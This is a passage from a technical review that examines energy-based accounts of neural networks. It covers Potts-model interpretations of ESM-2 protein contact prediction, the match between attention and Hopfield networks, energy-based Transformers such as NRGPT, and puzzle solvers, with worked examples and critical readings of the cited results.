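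Some of that accuracy may come from the test proteins' similarity to the training data. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, found that precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points on newer, dissimilar proteins, although these may also have been harder. He traced the contact signal to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much each position draws on the others. Couplings could plausibly appear there, because *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (2023) showed that a simplified attention layer, whose attention weights don't depend on the input, has exactly the mathematical form of a Potts model predicting one position from the rest.

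But ESM-2 doesn't seem to compute couplings the way a Potts model does. When Zhang and colleagues hid most of a protein and gradually revealed the sequence around two touching segments, the predicted contact often appeared all at once. In one case it was absent with 13 neighbouring residues visible on each side and fully present with 14. They concluded that the model recognises pairs of short sequence patterns and looks up how they interact.

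Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this another way by consistently renaming the amino acids, for example by turning every alanine into a lysine. Renaming preserves all correlations between positions, and they proved that a Potts model's predicted contacts stay the same. ESM-2 kept an average of 1.5 per cent of its original predicted contacts across nine proteins. When they swapped only chemically similar amino acids, it kept 66 per cent.

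The comparison is a little unfair, because the Potts model gets a fresh fit to the renamed sequences while ESM-2 keeps its old weights. But MSA Transformer, a related model that reads the whole renamed alignment, kept only 15 per cent. Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contact predictions don't prove a language model derives them from correlations. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account quite well, since a model that looks up stored patterns would no longer match them under new names. The tables they extracted describe how ESM-2 responds to a particular sequence, whereas a Potts model's couplings are the model's own parameters.

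## Does the link between attention and Hopfield networks explain Transformers?

ESM-2 is a Transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each token (a word, part of a word or, in ESM-2, an amino acid) draw information from the others. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) showed that a simplified attention layer performs exactly one update of a newer kind of Hopfield network. This raised the hope that the theory of associative memory could explain Transformers too. So far the link has led to some modest improvements to Transformers, but it has revealed little about trained Transformers that people couldn't already see in the attention weights.

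### A sharper energy

The newer networks began with Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*. A Hebbian network recalls only about 0.138N random patterns, and they blamed the shape of its energy. Apart from constants, that energy is −Σ(ξ^μ·s)², where ξ^μ·s multiplies pattern μ by the state s unit by unit and adds up the results, which gives N times their overlap. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power:

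E = −Σ (ξ^μ·s)ⁿ  (over all stored patterns μ)

In a network of 100 units, a pattern that matches the state in every unit has ξ^μ·s = 100, and one that matches in 60 units and differs in 40 has ξ^μ·s = 20. The perfect match contributes 25 times as much to the energy as the partial match when n = 2, and 625 times as much when n = 4, so at the higher n it takes far more partial matches to outweigh it.

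A network of three units that stores the four patterns (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) is enough to show the difference. With n = 2, all eight possible states have an energy of −12, so the network cannot retrieve any of the patterns. With n = 3, the four stored patterns have an energy of −24 and the other four states have an energy of +24.

The capacity follows from the same comparison of signal and noise as in the classical network. For P random patterns, the ratio of signal to typical noise is

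√(N^(n−1) / ((2n−3)!! P))

where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. With n = 2 this is the classical √(N/P). With larger n, the number of patterns can grow in proportion to N^(n−1). For recall without any errors, 100 units should hold about 11 patterns if n = 2, 360 if n = 3 and 7,240 if n = 4. Krotov and Hopfield stored 2,000 patterns in such a network and ran it from 10,000 random states. It failed with n = 2 and n = 3, usually recalled a pattern perfectly with n = 4, and always did so from n = 5 upwards.

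The extra capacity costs storage. A classical network of 100 units has 4,950 separate weights, whereas a list of 2,000 patterns has 200,000 entries. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) points out a related limit. Krotov and Hopfield later built the network from ordinary connections between pairs of neurons by adding hidden neurons, and that version can store at most a number of patterns proportional to the number of hidden neurons. (The 2026 paper proposes a design that escapes this limit.)

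Storing patterns as a list should make them easier to read, because they no longer blend together in shared weights. Krotov and Hopfield tested something close to this by training 2,000 memories to classify handwritten digits. With n = 2 or 3, the memories didn't look like digits, and most counted towards three to five different classes. With n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40 per cent counted towards a single class. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributed less than 90 per cent as much to the decision as the leading one. One can explain such a decision by showing the memory that the image resembled.

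They also proved that a dense associative memory limited to one update is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The case n = 2 corresponds to rectified linear units, the most common choice in deep learning. So an ordinary network already counts as an associative memory in this sense, and its memories are the ones that don't look like digits. Raising n, rather than the equivalence itself, made the memories readable.

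### From energy to attention

In 2017 Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential, which raises the capacity to about 2^(N/2) patterns for N units. At that limit the basins of attraction shrink to nothing. For 100 units, their formula gives about 10^15 patterns if they only have to be stable, and about 10^8 if the network also has to correct ten wrong bits.

Ramsauer and colleagues then let the patterns and the state take any real values, and used the energy

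E = −(1/β) ln Σ e^(β ξ^μ·s) + ½ s·s + constant

Here β is the inverse temperature, 1/T. The first term, known as log-sum-exp, is low when the state lines up with at least one pattern. The second term stops the state from growing without limit.

The update rule comes from replacing the first term with its tangent at the current state. This turns the energy into a simple bowl, whose lowest point is

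s_new = Σ p_μ ξ^μ,  with p_μ = e^(β ξ^μ·s) / Σ e^(β ξ^ν·s)

The softmax formula produces the weights p_μ, which are positive and add up to one. The new state is therefore a weighted average of the stored patterns, with the most weight on those most similar to the old state. Because the first term curves downwards, it never rises above its tangent, so the true energy never rises above the bowl. The two are equal at the current state, so moving to the bottom of the bowl can't raise the energy.

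Take the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the starting state, or query, (0.8, 0.2). The products ξ^μ·s are 0.8 and 0.2. At β = 1 the weights are about 0.65 and 0.35, and at β = 10 they are about 0.998 and 0.002. Repeating the update gives:

| State | β = 1 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.800, 0.200) |
| After one update | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.998, 0.002) |
| After two updates | (0.57, 0.43) | (1.000, 0.000) |
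| Attractor | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.000, 0.000) |

At β = 10 the network recalls the first pattern almost perfectly in one step. At β = 1 it slides towards the average of the two patterns, and its final state doesn't depend on the query. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) gives a condition that guarantees the energy has only one basin, and for these two patterns it holds whenever β is below 2. With more patterns, the network also has attractors that average a few similar ones. Ramsauer and colleagues call these metastable states, and they resemble the mixtures in a classical network. The group's tutorial, ml-jku's *hopfield layers*, demonstrates this with cartoon pictures. The network restores the right picture at β = 8 and returns several superimposed at β = 0.5.

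Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the capacity grows exponentially with N if the patterns are random points at the same distance from the origin, that distance grows like √N, and β is large enough. They also proved that one update is nearly always enough when a pattern is well separated from the rest, meaning that its product with itself is much larger than its product with any other pattern. The capacity guarantee is weak at small sizes. In their two worked examples, the formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75, though the real capacity may be far higher.

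A Transformer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Attention compares a query with every key, applies softmax with β = 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the keys, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. If the query is the state and the keys are the stored patterns, these weights are exactly those of the Hopfield update. In a head of BERT, the language model that Ramsauer and colleagues studied, d is 64 and β is ⅛. With those numbers, the conditions of the capacity theorem hold only if the keys' norms, relative to √d, are more than twice those of the patterns in the 75-dimensional case.

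### What the match leaves out

The Hopfield update returns an average of the patterns it compared with the state, but attention returns an average of the values. To obtain the standard attention layer, Ramsauer and colleagues first write the values as keys multiplied by another matrix, then replace the combined matrix with a free one. After that replacement, the guarantee no longer holds. If the first and second keys in the example above have values (0, 3) and (3, 0), the output at β = 10 is about (0.01, 2.99). This output points toward the wrong pattern, and the energy without its constant term rises from −0.46 to about 1.49.

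Alswaidan and Varner state the equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks for the case where the keys and values both equal the stored patterns. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states it for a single attention head without learned projections. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues allow learned matrices in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (2025), but attention is a step down their energy function only if the value matrix is a multiple of the product of the query and key matrices. They note that real models usually lack this restriction, which makes them more powerful.

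A Transformer layer also applies the update only once. For well-separated patterns this makes little difference, but at β = 1 the single update gave (0.65, 0.35) while the attractor was (0.50, 0.50). In such cases a theorem about attractors doesn't describe what the layer outputs. Stacking layers doesn't repeat the same update either, because each layer usually has its own matrices and hence its own energy function.

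The theory assumes that the stored patterns stay fixed while the state changes. In a model such as BERT, every token supplies both queries and keys, and all the tokens change together. Even for classical Hopfield networks, the convergence proof fails when units update simultaneously. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by updating only one token. This suits text generation, where a model reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens. But the stored keys differ from layer to layer, so the energy function for the new token still changes between layers.

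Finally, each Transformer layer normalises (rescales) the tokens' vectors and passes them through a feed-forward network. The energy of Ramsauer and colleagues includes neither step. Krotov and Hopfield's equivalence covers a network with one hidden layer, but that network takes its input from some units and writes its output to others. A Transformer's feed-forward network adds its output to the same vector it took as input, so to descend an energy of their kind it would need matching incoming and outgoing weights, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

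### How defenders have replied

The best reply is that a single update can be better than continuing to an attractor. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) describes a small attention model trained to remove the noise from a data point after seeing a series of clean ones. If all the clean points lie at the same distance from the origin, the best possible estimate is a softmax-weighted average, with β equal to one divided by the variance of the noise. Given enough clean examples, one update computes this estimate, and continuing to an attractor makes it worse. In the two-pattern example, if both patterns are equally likely and the noise has variance 1, the best estimate for the query (0.8, 0.2) is (0.65, 0.35), which one update gives. Continuing to the attractor at (0.50, 0.50) discards the evidence in the query.

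This solution emerged from training. In one task, the learned matrices were almost exact multiples of the identity matrix, with a combined scale of 0.327, close to the ideal ⅓. Normalisation also helps, since it puts vectors at roughly equal distances from the origin. But Smart and colleagues chose tasks that one attention layer can solve, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to learn matrices this simple. Their defence also gives up the attractors, which were the main reason for calling the network a memory. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) similarly interprets each attention or feed-forward update as only a single step down an energy.

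Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, instead put back something that the match had left out. A fuller version of the Hopfield network has hidden units that take time to respond, and ordinary attention appears only if they respond instantly. Letting them respond slowly gives

hₗ = αhₗ₋₁ + (1 − α) × (the attention scores of layer l)

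The scores are the products of queries and keys before softmax. Each layer now applies softmax to h, which carries over some of the scores from earlier layers. With α = 0.5 and no extra parameters, this change lowered a small GPT-2 model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.87 to 20.70. For a more modern design based on LLaMA, perplexity fell only from 14.49 to 14.29. The change also reduced a known fault of deep Transformers, in which the vectors for different tokens become nearly identical.

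This is a real gain, and the idea came from the Hopfield equations. But other researchers had already tried reusing attention scores for practical reasons. Masumura and Taki also acknowledge that they don't tie the two sets of weights between visible and hidden units, which breaks the assumption behind the proof that the energy falls. Ren and colleagues got smaller gains from treating attention as an optimization step and borrowing faster optimization methods. Their best variant matched the loss of a standard 160-million-parameter model with 15.7 per cent fewer training tokens.

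Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, address the role of context, such as the worked examples in a prompt. In their model, context gives each memory a bonus before the query chooses among them. The correct memory, out of P, gets a weight of at least 1 − ε if

(lead from the query) + λ × (lead from the context) ≥ (1/β) ln((1 − ε)(P − 1)/ε)

where λ is the strength of the context. In the two-pattern example at β = 1, a weight of 90 per cent requires a total lead of 2.2. The query supplies 0.6, so the context would have to supply the other 1.6.

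They then tested a first-order approximation of this model on Llama-3-8B, a trained language model. They report that context first narrows the set of relevant memories and the query then picks one out. This comes closer than most of the other studies to testing the theory on a working model. However, earlier interpretability research, which they cite, had already suggested the same two phases, in which the model first works out the task and then carries it out. The first-order version presumably also omits the feedback from retrieval to context, a second-order term that is one of the theory's more distinctive features.

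### Sorting BERT's attention heads

Ramsauer and colleagues applied their theory to BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. Each of its layers contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each head, they counted the smallest number of tokens that together received 90 per cent of the attention, and took the median over many inputs. For inputs of 512 tokens, this gave four classes:

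| Tokens receiving 90 per cent of the attention | Interpretation | Where most common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| more than 256 | average of nearly everything | first layer |
| 65 to 256 | large metastable state | layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | medium metastable state | last layers |
| 16 or fewer | small metastable state or single pattern | layers 6 to 8 |

They suggested replacing the broadest heads with fixed averages that don't depend on the tokens' content. Each replacement would need 1,024 parameters to set its attention weights, compared with 98,304 in a standard head. They guessed that the heads in the last layers gather the information needed for the task, and recommended concentrating on those to improve the model.

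Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT and tracked how the classes of heads developed. Many heads in the middle layers switched to narrow attention after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply for the second time. These heads then barely changed for the rest of training, and the researchers wondered whether the switch was useful or harmful. The mathematics may explain why such heads get stuck. The learning signal that passes through softmax depends on products of the attention weights, such as p₁p₂. In the two-pattern example, this product is 0.23 at β = 1 but only 0.002 at β = 10, so a head that retrieves sharply receives little learning signal.

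### Was the Hopfield theory needed?

*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had found the broad heads a year earlier without an energy function. It measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread out. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, gave no word more than about 10 per cent of their attention, and the study described their output as roughly a "bag-of-vectors". *Opening the Black Box* (2023), which also needed no energy function, later used the same measure on a few inputs from tasks unrelated to language. Attention was most focused in layers 6 to 11, and layer 6 was the most focused on average. This roughly agrees with the Hopfield analysis.

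Ramsauer and colleagues used the attention weights from a single update to count how many tokens a head averages. This count can't establish that the average is an attractor. In the two-pattern example at β = 1, both patterns are needed to reach 90 per cent of the attention weight, but the output is still some way from the attractor. The narrowest class also includes both heads that pick out one token and heads that average sixteen. A real test of the theory would compare a trained head's output with the attractor its keys imply, or use the separation between keys to predict something that the attention weights don't already show.

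Attention also matches models other than Hopfield networks. A simplified attention layer has the form of the Potts model used for proteins, and Ren and colleagues list derivations of attention-like layers from denoising, data compression and regression. Each account may be useful, but because attention fits so many theories, its match with Hopfield networks is weak evidence that a trained Transformer works by retrieving memories.

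The memory interpretation is most convincing when engineers decide what the network stores. In experiments on drug design, Ramsauer and colleagues used training molecules as the keys and their known properties as the values. The network bases each prediction on a weighted average of the properties of similar molecules, and a chemist could list the molecules that counted most. That list would come close to explaining the prediction, but it wouldn't show why those molecules counted as similar, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. Ramsauer and colleagues also tried settings that let training alter the stored patterns, after which a pattern may no longer correspond to any real molecule.

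## What happens when a modern model is built to descend an energy?

Ramsauer and colleagues found an energy function for a simplified version of the existing attention layer. Other researchers have instead built language models and puzzle solvers that produce their answers by lowering an energy. These models work, at least at small sizes. But making a language model follow one energy formula throughout worsens its predictions, and a low energy doesn't always indicate a good answer.

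Researchers can build such a model in two ways. They can write a formula for the energy and define each layer as a step against its gradient, the direction in which the energy rises fastest. Or they can have a network output a single number, called the energy, and train the network so that lowering this number leads to good predictions. With a formula, anyone can see which terms the energy contains, as in a Hopfield network, but a learned energy comes out of a network that is as hard to inspect as any other.

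### Layers made from an energy formula

Benjamin Hoover, Dmitry Krotov and others introduced the Energy Transformer in 2023. It fills in the missing patches of an image by updating all the tokens to lower a single energy, the sum of an attention term and a Hopfield-style term for the feed-forward network. This suits pattern completion, where the missing tokens have to change a lot and the visible ones hardly at all. A GPT-style language model instead turns every token into the one that follows, and each token may draw only on those before it. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) report in *NRGPT* that imposing this restriction on the Energy Transformer breaks its guarantee that the energy always falls.

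Their own model, NRGPT, gives each token a separate energy. If g_A is the normalised vector of token A, the energy is

E_A = −(1/β) Σ ln Σ e^(β g_B·Jg_A) + F(g_A)

where the outer sum runs over attention heads, the inner sum runs over the earlier tokens B, and F is the feed-forward term. Each head has its own matrix J, which combines the usual query and key matrices. Moving g_A against the gradient of a head's term adds

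Σ p_B Jᵀg_B

where the p_B are the softmax attention weights. So J determines not only how much attention A pays to B but also what B passes on, which in an ordinary Transformer depends on separate value and projection matrices.

The feed-forward network is restricted too. Suppose a hidden unit adds the value of feature 1 to feature 2 whenever feature 1 is positive, and feature 2 has no effect on feature 1. No energy function has this update as its gradient, because a gradient requires the two features to influence each other equally. This is the same symmetry as the Hopfield network's wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ. For example, descending the energy −g₁g₂ adds feature 1 to feature 2, but it also adds feature 2 to feature 1. A unit therefore can't apply a one-way rule such as "if this word is a country, prepare to name its capital" without also applying the reverse.

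Dehmamy and colleagues relax this by multiplying the gradient by a learned matrix, which can bring back some one-way effects. But their proof of descent severely restricts that matrix. If the model normalises its vectors and the matrix doesn't depend on the input, the matrix must be a positive multiple of the normalisation's scale factors. Finally, every layer must descend the same energy, so all the layers share one set of weights.

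The resulting guarantee is weaker than Hopfield's. The first token's energy depends on no other token, so it falls until the token settles. The second token's energy can then only fall, and so on along the sequence, but a later token's energy may rise until the earlier tokens settle. The proof also calculates each change in energy with the chain rule, which is exact only for very small steps. The language models described below take six or twelve steps on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, and many of those tokens may never reach the stage that the proof covers.

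On simple problems, the models do settle. ListOps is a set of nested exercises such as finding the sum of a number, a maximum and a median. With 64 tokens and 30 steps, every token ended at a lower energy than it started with, although the energy of some rose along the way. A 100-step model with an unrestricted matrix solved every problem and settled, as most of Hopfield's asymmetric networks did, though nothing guaranteed it would.

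### The cost of the constraint

Dehmamy and colleagues trained NRGPT on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the data behind GPT-2, and compared it with an ordinary GPT and with a GPT that reuses one layer's weights at every step. The table gives each model's loss on unseen text, where lower is better, once with layer width held equal and once with parameter count held roughly equal.

| Model | Parameters (equal width) | Loss | Parameters (similar size) | Loss |
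| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 124 million | 2.921 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| GPT with shared weights | 85 million | 3.454 | 126 million | 3.08 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.467 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At equal width, weight sharing accounts for almost the whole gap. It raises the loss by 0.533, and the energy formula adds only 0.013, which is less than the variation between training runs. But sharing weights also removes about a third of the parameters, so this comparison partly measures the effect of a smaller model. When the models have similar numbers of parameters, sharing raises the loss by only 0.15, and the energy formula raises it by another 0.22. Perplexity is then about 19 without sharing, 22 with sharing, and 27 with both sharing and the energy formula.

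The comparison at similar size seems the better guide to how much the energy formula hurts performance, though it may overstate the effect, because NRGPT was more sensitive to training settings than the other models and better tuning might close some of the 0.22 gap. NRGPT also needs up to twice as much computation as a weight-shared GPT with the same number of parameters. But it overfitted less on a small Shakespeare dataset, and on ListOps it passed 80 per cent accuracy at nearly the same size as the weight-shared GPT (24,000 parameters for one version, against 23,000). It also scored slightly higher than both other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its 29.3 per cent is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise readers not to give the result much weight.

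They also report that the conditions guaranteeing descent "don't necessarily lead to the best performing models". *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* is consistent with this, because its method, causal energy minimisation, gives up more of the guarantee and loses less accuracy. The method gives each layer its own energy, so different layers can have different weights. Within a layer, the key matrix also serves as the value matrix, and the query matrix also serves as the output matrix. In the feed-forward network, the matrix that expands a token's vector also shrinks it back. This sharing removes about half of the attention parameters and a third of the feed-forward ones.

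Models built entirely from such layers reached perplexities comparable to those of standard Llama-style models with 86 to 256 million parameters. The energy-based models took two steps per layer instead of one. Running an ordinary layer twice gave little or no benefit, so the second step seems to help because of the energy structure. A third step brought no consistent gain. The attention layers also needed an extra diagonal term in the matrix that compares tokens.

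This is good evidence that tying weights within a layer does little harm. But each layer descends a different energy, so no single quantity has to fall from the first layer to the last. Even within one layer, guaranteed descent doesn't lead to an attractor. A plain step of any size lowers the attention energy, by the same tangent argument that worked for the Hopfield update. However, this energy lacks the term that Ramsauer and colleagues used to stop the state from growing, so before any normalisation it has no minimum for the state to settle in. The full models also multiply each step by a learned matrix, and nothing ensures that the resulting step lowers the energy.

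### Networks that output an energy

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, chose the learned kind of energy. Their network reads the context together with a candidate prediction and outputs one number for the pair. To predict the next token, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random prediction.
2. Compute the energy of the context and the prediction together.
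3. Compute the gradient of that energy with respect to the prediction, and move the prediction a step downhill.
4. Repeat. The language models took two or three steps during training.

Training compares the final prediction with the real next token and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This requires computing gradients of gradients, but it avoids the partition function that made Boltzmann machines slow to train.

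Training also leaves the energy's value largely unconstrained. Predictions depend only on the energy's slopes, so one could add 100 to every energy for one context and subtract 100 for another without changing any prediction or the training error. Comparing the energies of candidates for the same context is more reliable, because the slopes determine the difference between any two of them. But training shapes the slopes mainly along the downhill paths followed during training.

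Gladstone and colleagues show sentences in which predictable words such as "the" and "but" end at lower energies than harder ones such as "fox" and "problem", and they conclude that the energy measures uncertainty. In video, they similarly found that the energy fell once a large object came into view. The pattern may well be real, but it depends on comparing energies across contexts, and the training objective doesn't require those energies to be comparable. A few examples can't establish how reliable the pattern is.

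The main claim for the Energy-Based Transformer is that its error falls faster than a modern standard Transformer's as one adds training data, parameters or some other resource. This scaling rate was up to 35 per cent higher, though in language modelling the advantage was only slight for parameters and total computation. A model that scales faster can still perform worse at the sizes tested. In one comparison under identical training, the Energy-Based Transformer had the worse perplexity on its training corpus (33.43 against 31.36) but did better on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6).

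The largest models had 800 million parameters. Gladstone and colleagues expect the advantage to grow at the scale of commercial models, with a thousand times more data and parameters, but that extrapolates far beyond the scales they tested. Many of their scaling runs used a version tuned for stable training. The version tuned to benefit from extra steps scaled at least as fast but started from a higher error.

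Each prediction also takes a lot of computation. *Energy-Guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) puts a prediction with two downhill steps at the equivalent of seven ordinary passes through the network, over a sequence twice as long. But the user can devote more computation to a hard token by taking more steps, or by generating several candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy. Doing both improved perplexity on unfamiliar data by up to 29 per cent. A standard Transformer can't run extra passes on a single token, though larger ones can write out their reasoning at length. The models in this study were too small to benefit from that, so the comparison leaves out the main way language models now use extra computation.

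### A puzzle solver that descends an energy

The best results so far come from puzzles. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 1.8 million parameters to solve difficult Sudokus. The model keeps a hidden state with one vector for each cell of the board, moves the state down a learned energy, and then converts it into digits. The slope of the energy determines each update, and the model stops when the slope is nearly flat. It also uses the energy's value to choose among several attempts.

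The model solved 99.4 per cent of 422,786 test puzzles on the first attempt. Making eight attempts and keeping the one with the lowest energy raised the share solved to 99.92 per cent, leaving about 340 puzzles unsolved instead of about 2,500. Stopping when the slope was nearly flat reduced the number of 21-step rounds from 64 to an average of 5.6, with no loss of accuracy. With eight attempts and early stopping, the model used about 1/345 as much computation as a rival model that makes 128 attempts.

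The energy probably helps, but a model can do well without one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the downhill steps with an update that the network learned directly, first-attempt accuracy fell from 98.96 to 60.05 per cent. However, they kept a training procedure designed for energy descent, which may explain part of the drop. Other looped models that learn their updates directly reach 87 to 98 per cent on the same benchmark with their own training procedures.

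In a more revealing experiment, they tested a training penalty that encourages the state to stop moving when the answer is right and to keep moving when it is wrong. Without this penalty, accuracy was only 45.32 per cent. A flat slope is a good stopping signal in this model largely because the researchers trained it to be one. An energy function guarantees only that the state can rest where the slope is flat, and it can rest at a wrong answer, just as a Hopfield network can settle in a spurious state.

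The results on mazes were less impressive. The model found the labelled shortest path in 87.4 per cent of cases and a shortest path, labelled or not, in 94.1 per cent. Choosing among five attempts added less than a percentage point to either figure. All the tests used structured puzzles, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for language.

### Does a low energy mean a good answer?

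The mazes also exposed a fault in the energy, which sums one contribution from each cell. In an early version, the cells on the path contributed negative amounts. Longer paths have more of these cells, so some long detours had lower energy than shorter routes, and so counted as better. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every contribution to be positive or zero. They could find the fault because the length of a path through a maze is easy to measure. A similar bias in a language model would be much harder to notice.

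Energy-Based Transformers have shown a related problem. Gladstone and colleagues found that choosing the lowest-energy prediction from ten candidates was occasionally worse than choosing from two, probably because the larger group was more likely to contain a bad prediction with low energy. This happened less as training went on. Choosing from five candidates eventually improved perplexity by 10 to 14 per cent.

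Zhao and Tang got a much smaller benefit from the same idea. They trained an Energy-Based Transformer with 45 million parameters and generated eight candidate sets of predictions for each of 33,000 documents:

| Method | Perplexity | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the first candidate | 44.189 | none |
| Choose the lowest learned energy | 44.180 | 0.020% |
| Average all eight candidates | 44.147 | 0.094% |
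| Add statistics about what usually comes next | 43.419 | 1.742% |

Choosing by energy barely helped here, and simple averaging did better, but this doesn't prove that the energy was meaningless. Even averaging changed very little, which suggests that the eight candidates were nearly the same. Zhao and Tang also used a small model and chose one candidate for a whole stretch of text by its total energy, whereas Gladstone and colleagues chose separately for every token. Still, the result shows that one can't assume a learned energy is useful for selection without testing it on the model in question.

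Zhao and Tang also count the last row of the table as an energy method, because they write the final probabilities as a Hopfield-style energy. The formula combines the model's predictions with counts of which tokens followed the same few words in 24,000 training documents and earlier in the current one. If the counts get no weight, the formula reduces to the average of the eight candidates, so everything beyond the 0.094 per cent comes from the counts. Mixing word counts into a language model's predictions is reasonable, but the improvement is not evidence that the model's own energy was informative.

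Energies written from known rules did far better. For Sudoku, Zhao and Tang stored every valid way to fill each row, column and box, and gave a low energy to candidates whose probabilities matched valid arrangements. For mazes and a mixed set of pencil puzzles, they combined stored local patterns with penalties for breaking wider rules, such as leaving a path disconnected. An existing looped model produced 128 candidates for each puzzle. The percentages of puzzles solved were:

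| Puzzles | One attempt | Most confident candidate | Lowest rule-based energy | Best possible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | 89.31 | 98.58 | 98.83 | 98.83 |
| Pencil puzzles | 68.44 | 80.73 | 88.04 | 88.04 |
| Mazes | 89.10 | 97.80 | 99.30 | 99.30 |

Whenever a correct candidate existed, the rule-based energy picked one. But a program that only checked the rules should do equally well, because any completed Sudoku that keeps the original clues and breaks no rules is the solution. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of their Hopfield terms from that of a plain rule checker.

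They also ran a small test of an energy built into the architecture. They trained an Energy Transformer to solve Sudokus and generated 16 candidate solutions for each of 2,048 puzzles. Choosing the candidate with the lowest energy solved 1,574 puzzles, compared with 1,351 for a single attempt. Choosing the candidate with the highest average confidence, which can be computed for any network that outputs probabilities, also solved 1,574. The energy helped identify correct solutions, but in this test it was no better than average confidence.

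### Interpretability went unmeasured

None of the five papers on NRGPT, causal energy minimisation, Energy-Based Transformers, Energy-Based Reasoners and the Energy-guided Recursive Model measured interpretability. Their experiments measured prediction error, accuracy, computation and the variety of solutions found. None of the papers tried to explain a trained model's answer or checked whether its weights were easier to understand than an ordinary Transformer's.

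Dehmamy and colleagues expect several benefits from an explicit energy. Researchers could explore alternative solutions with methods from physics, stop early on easy problems, or add terms to the energy that steer the model away from undesirable outputs. They suggest that such steering would resist malicious prompts better than current methods do, but leave all of these ideas to future work. They also concede that early stopping would be unreliable in NRGPT as it stands, because the tokens move together and their energies can rise.

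The rule-based Sudoku energy comes closest to a readable account. It is a sum over rows, columns and boxes, so one can see which of these gave a candidate a high energy. That explains why the method rejected the candidate, but not how the network that proposed it produced its digits, since that network has no such energy.

NRGPT would allow a similar breakdown of the model's own computation. Each token's energy is the sum of one term for each attention head and one for the feed-forward network. A researcher could find which heads lowered the energy most during a particular prediction, then remove them and see whether the prediction changed. Dehmamy and colleagues plotted the total attention and feed-forward energies on ListOps, but did not break the attention energy down by head.

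## Do trained networks obey the physics they were built on?

NRGPT's designers restricted its weights so that they could prove its energy falls, at least for small steps. Other designers have relied on properties they only expected training to produce, such as a state that settles or a path that follows a smooth equation. Researchers have since tested several trained networks for these properties, and some lacked them but still gave good answers.

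### The shortcut in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples to solve 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus. A fast module and a slow module repeatedly update a hidden state z. One round of updates, called a segment, turns z into F(z), and the model runs up to 16 segments.

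The usual way to train such a loop is to store every intermediate state and pass the error back through all of them, which takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the state reaches a fixed point, z* = F(z*). Differentiating both sides with respect to a weight θ gives

dz*/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + J · dz*/dθ, and so dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where the matrix J measures how much a small change in z changes F(z). This method, implicit differentiation, shows how a weight affects the resting state without any record of how the state got there. Since the inverse is expensive to compute, Wang and colleagues expand it as I + J + J² + … and keep only the first term. Training then passes the error back through just the last update of each module.

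The shortcut is inaccurate when the state settles slowly, as a one-variable example shows. If F(z) = az + θ, the fixed point is θ/(1 − a) and its derivative with respect to θ is 1/(1 − a), but the shortcut always gives 1. When a = 0.1, the true derivative is 1.11, and four updates from z = 0 cover 99.99 per cent of the distance to the fixed point. When a = 0.9, the true derivative is 10, and four updates cover only 34 per cent.

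Wang and colleagues derived the shortcut for "idealized" behaviour, in which the network reaches a fixed point. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) pointed out that the real model made only four updates before the two used for training, so it was unlikely to have reached one. The plot offered as evidence of convergence came from a much longer run, and even there the state was still changing. Her Tiny Recursive Model instead passes the error back through a full round of updates. It solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus this way, compared with 56.5 per cent when it used the shortcut.

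### Easy puzzles that came undone

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the fixed-point assumption on the trained Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The assumption appeared to hold on the hard test puzzles, because once the model had found a solution, later segments did not change it. But when they blanked out one row, or even one cell, of completed grids, the model was stable on only about 75 per cent of them. It often filled in the blanks correctly within a few segments and then overwrote them with wrong digits. In rarer cases, it never solved a grid with only one digit missing. The architecture also does not prevent the model from changing the given digits.

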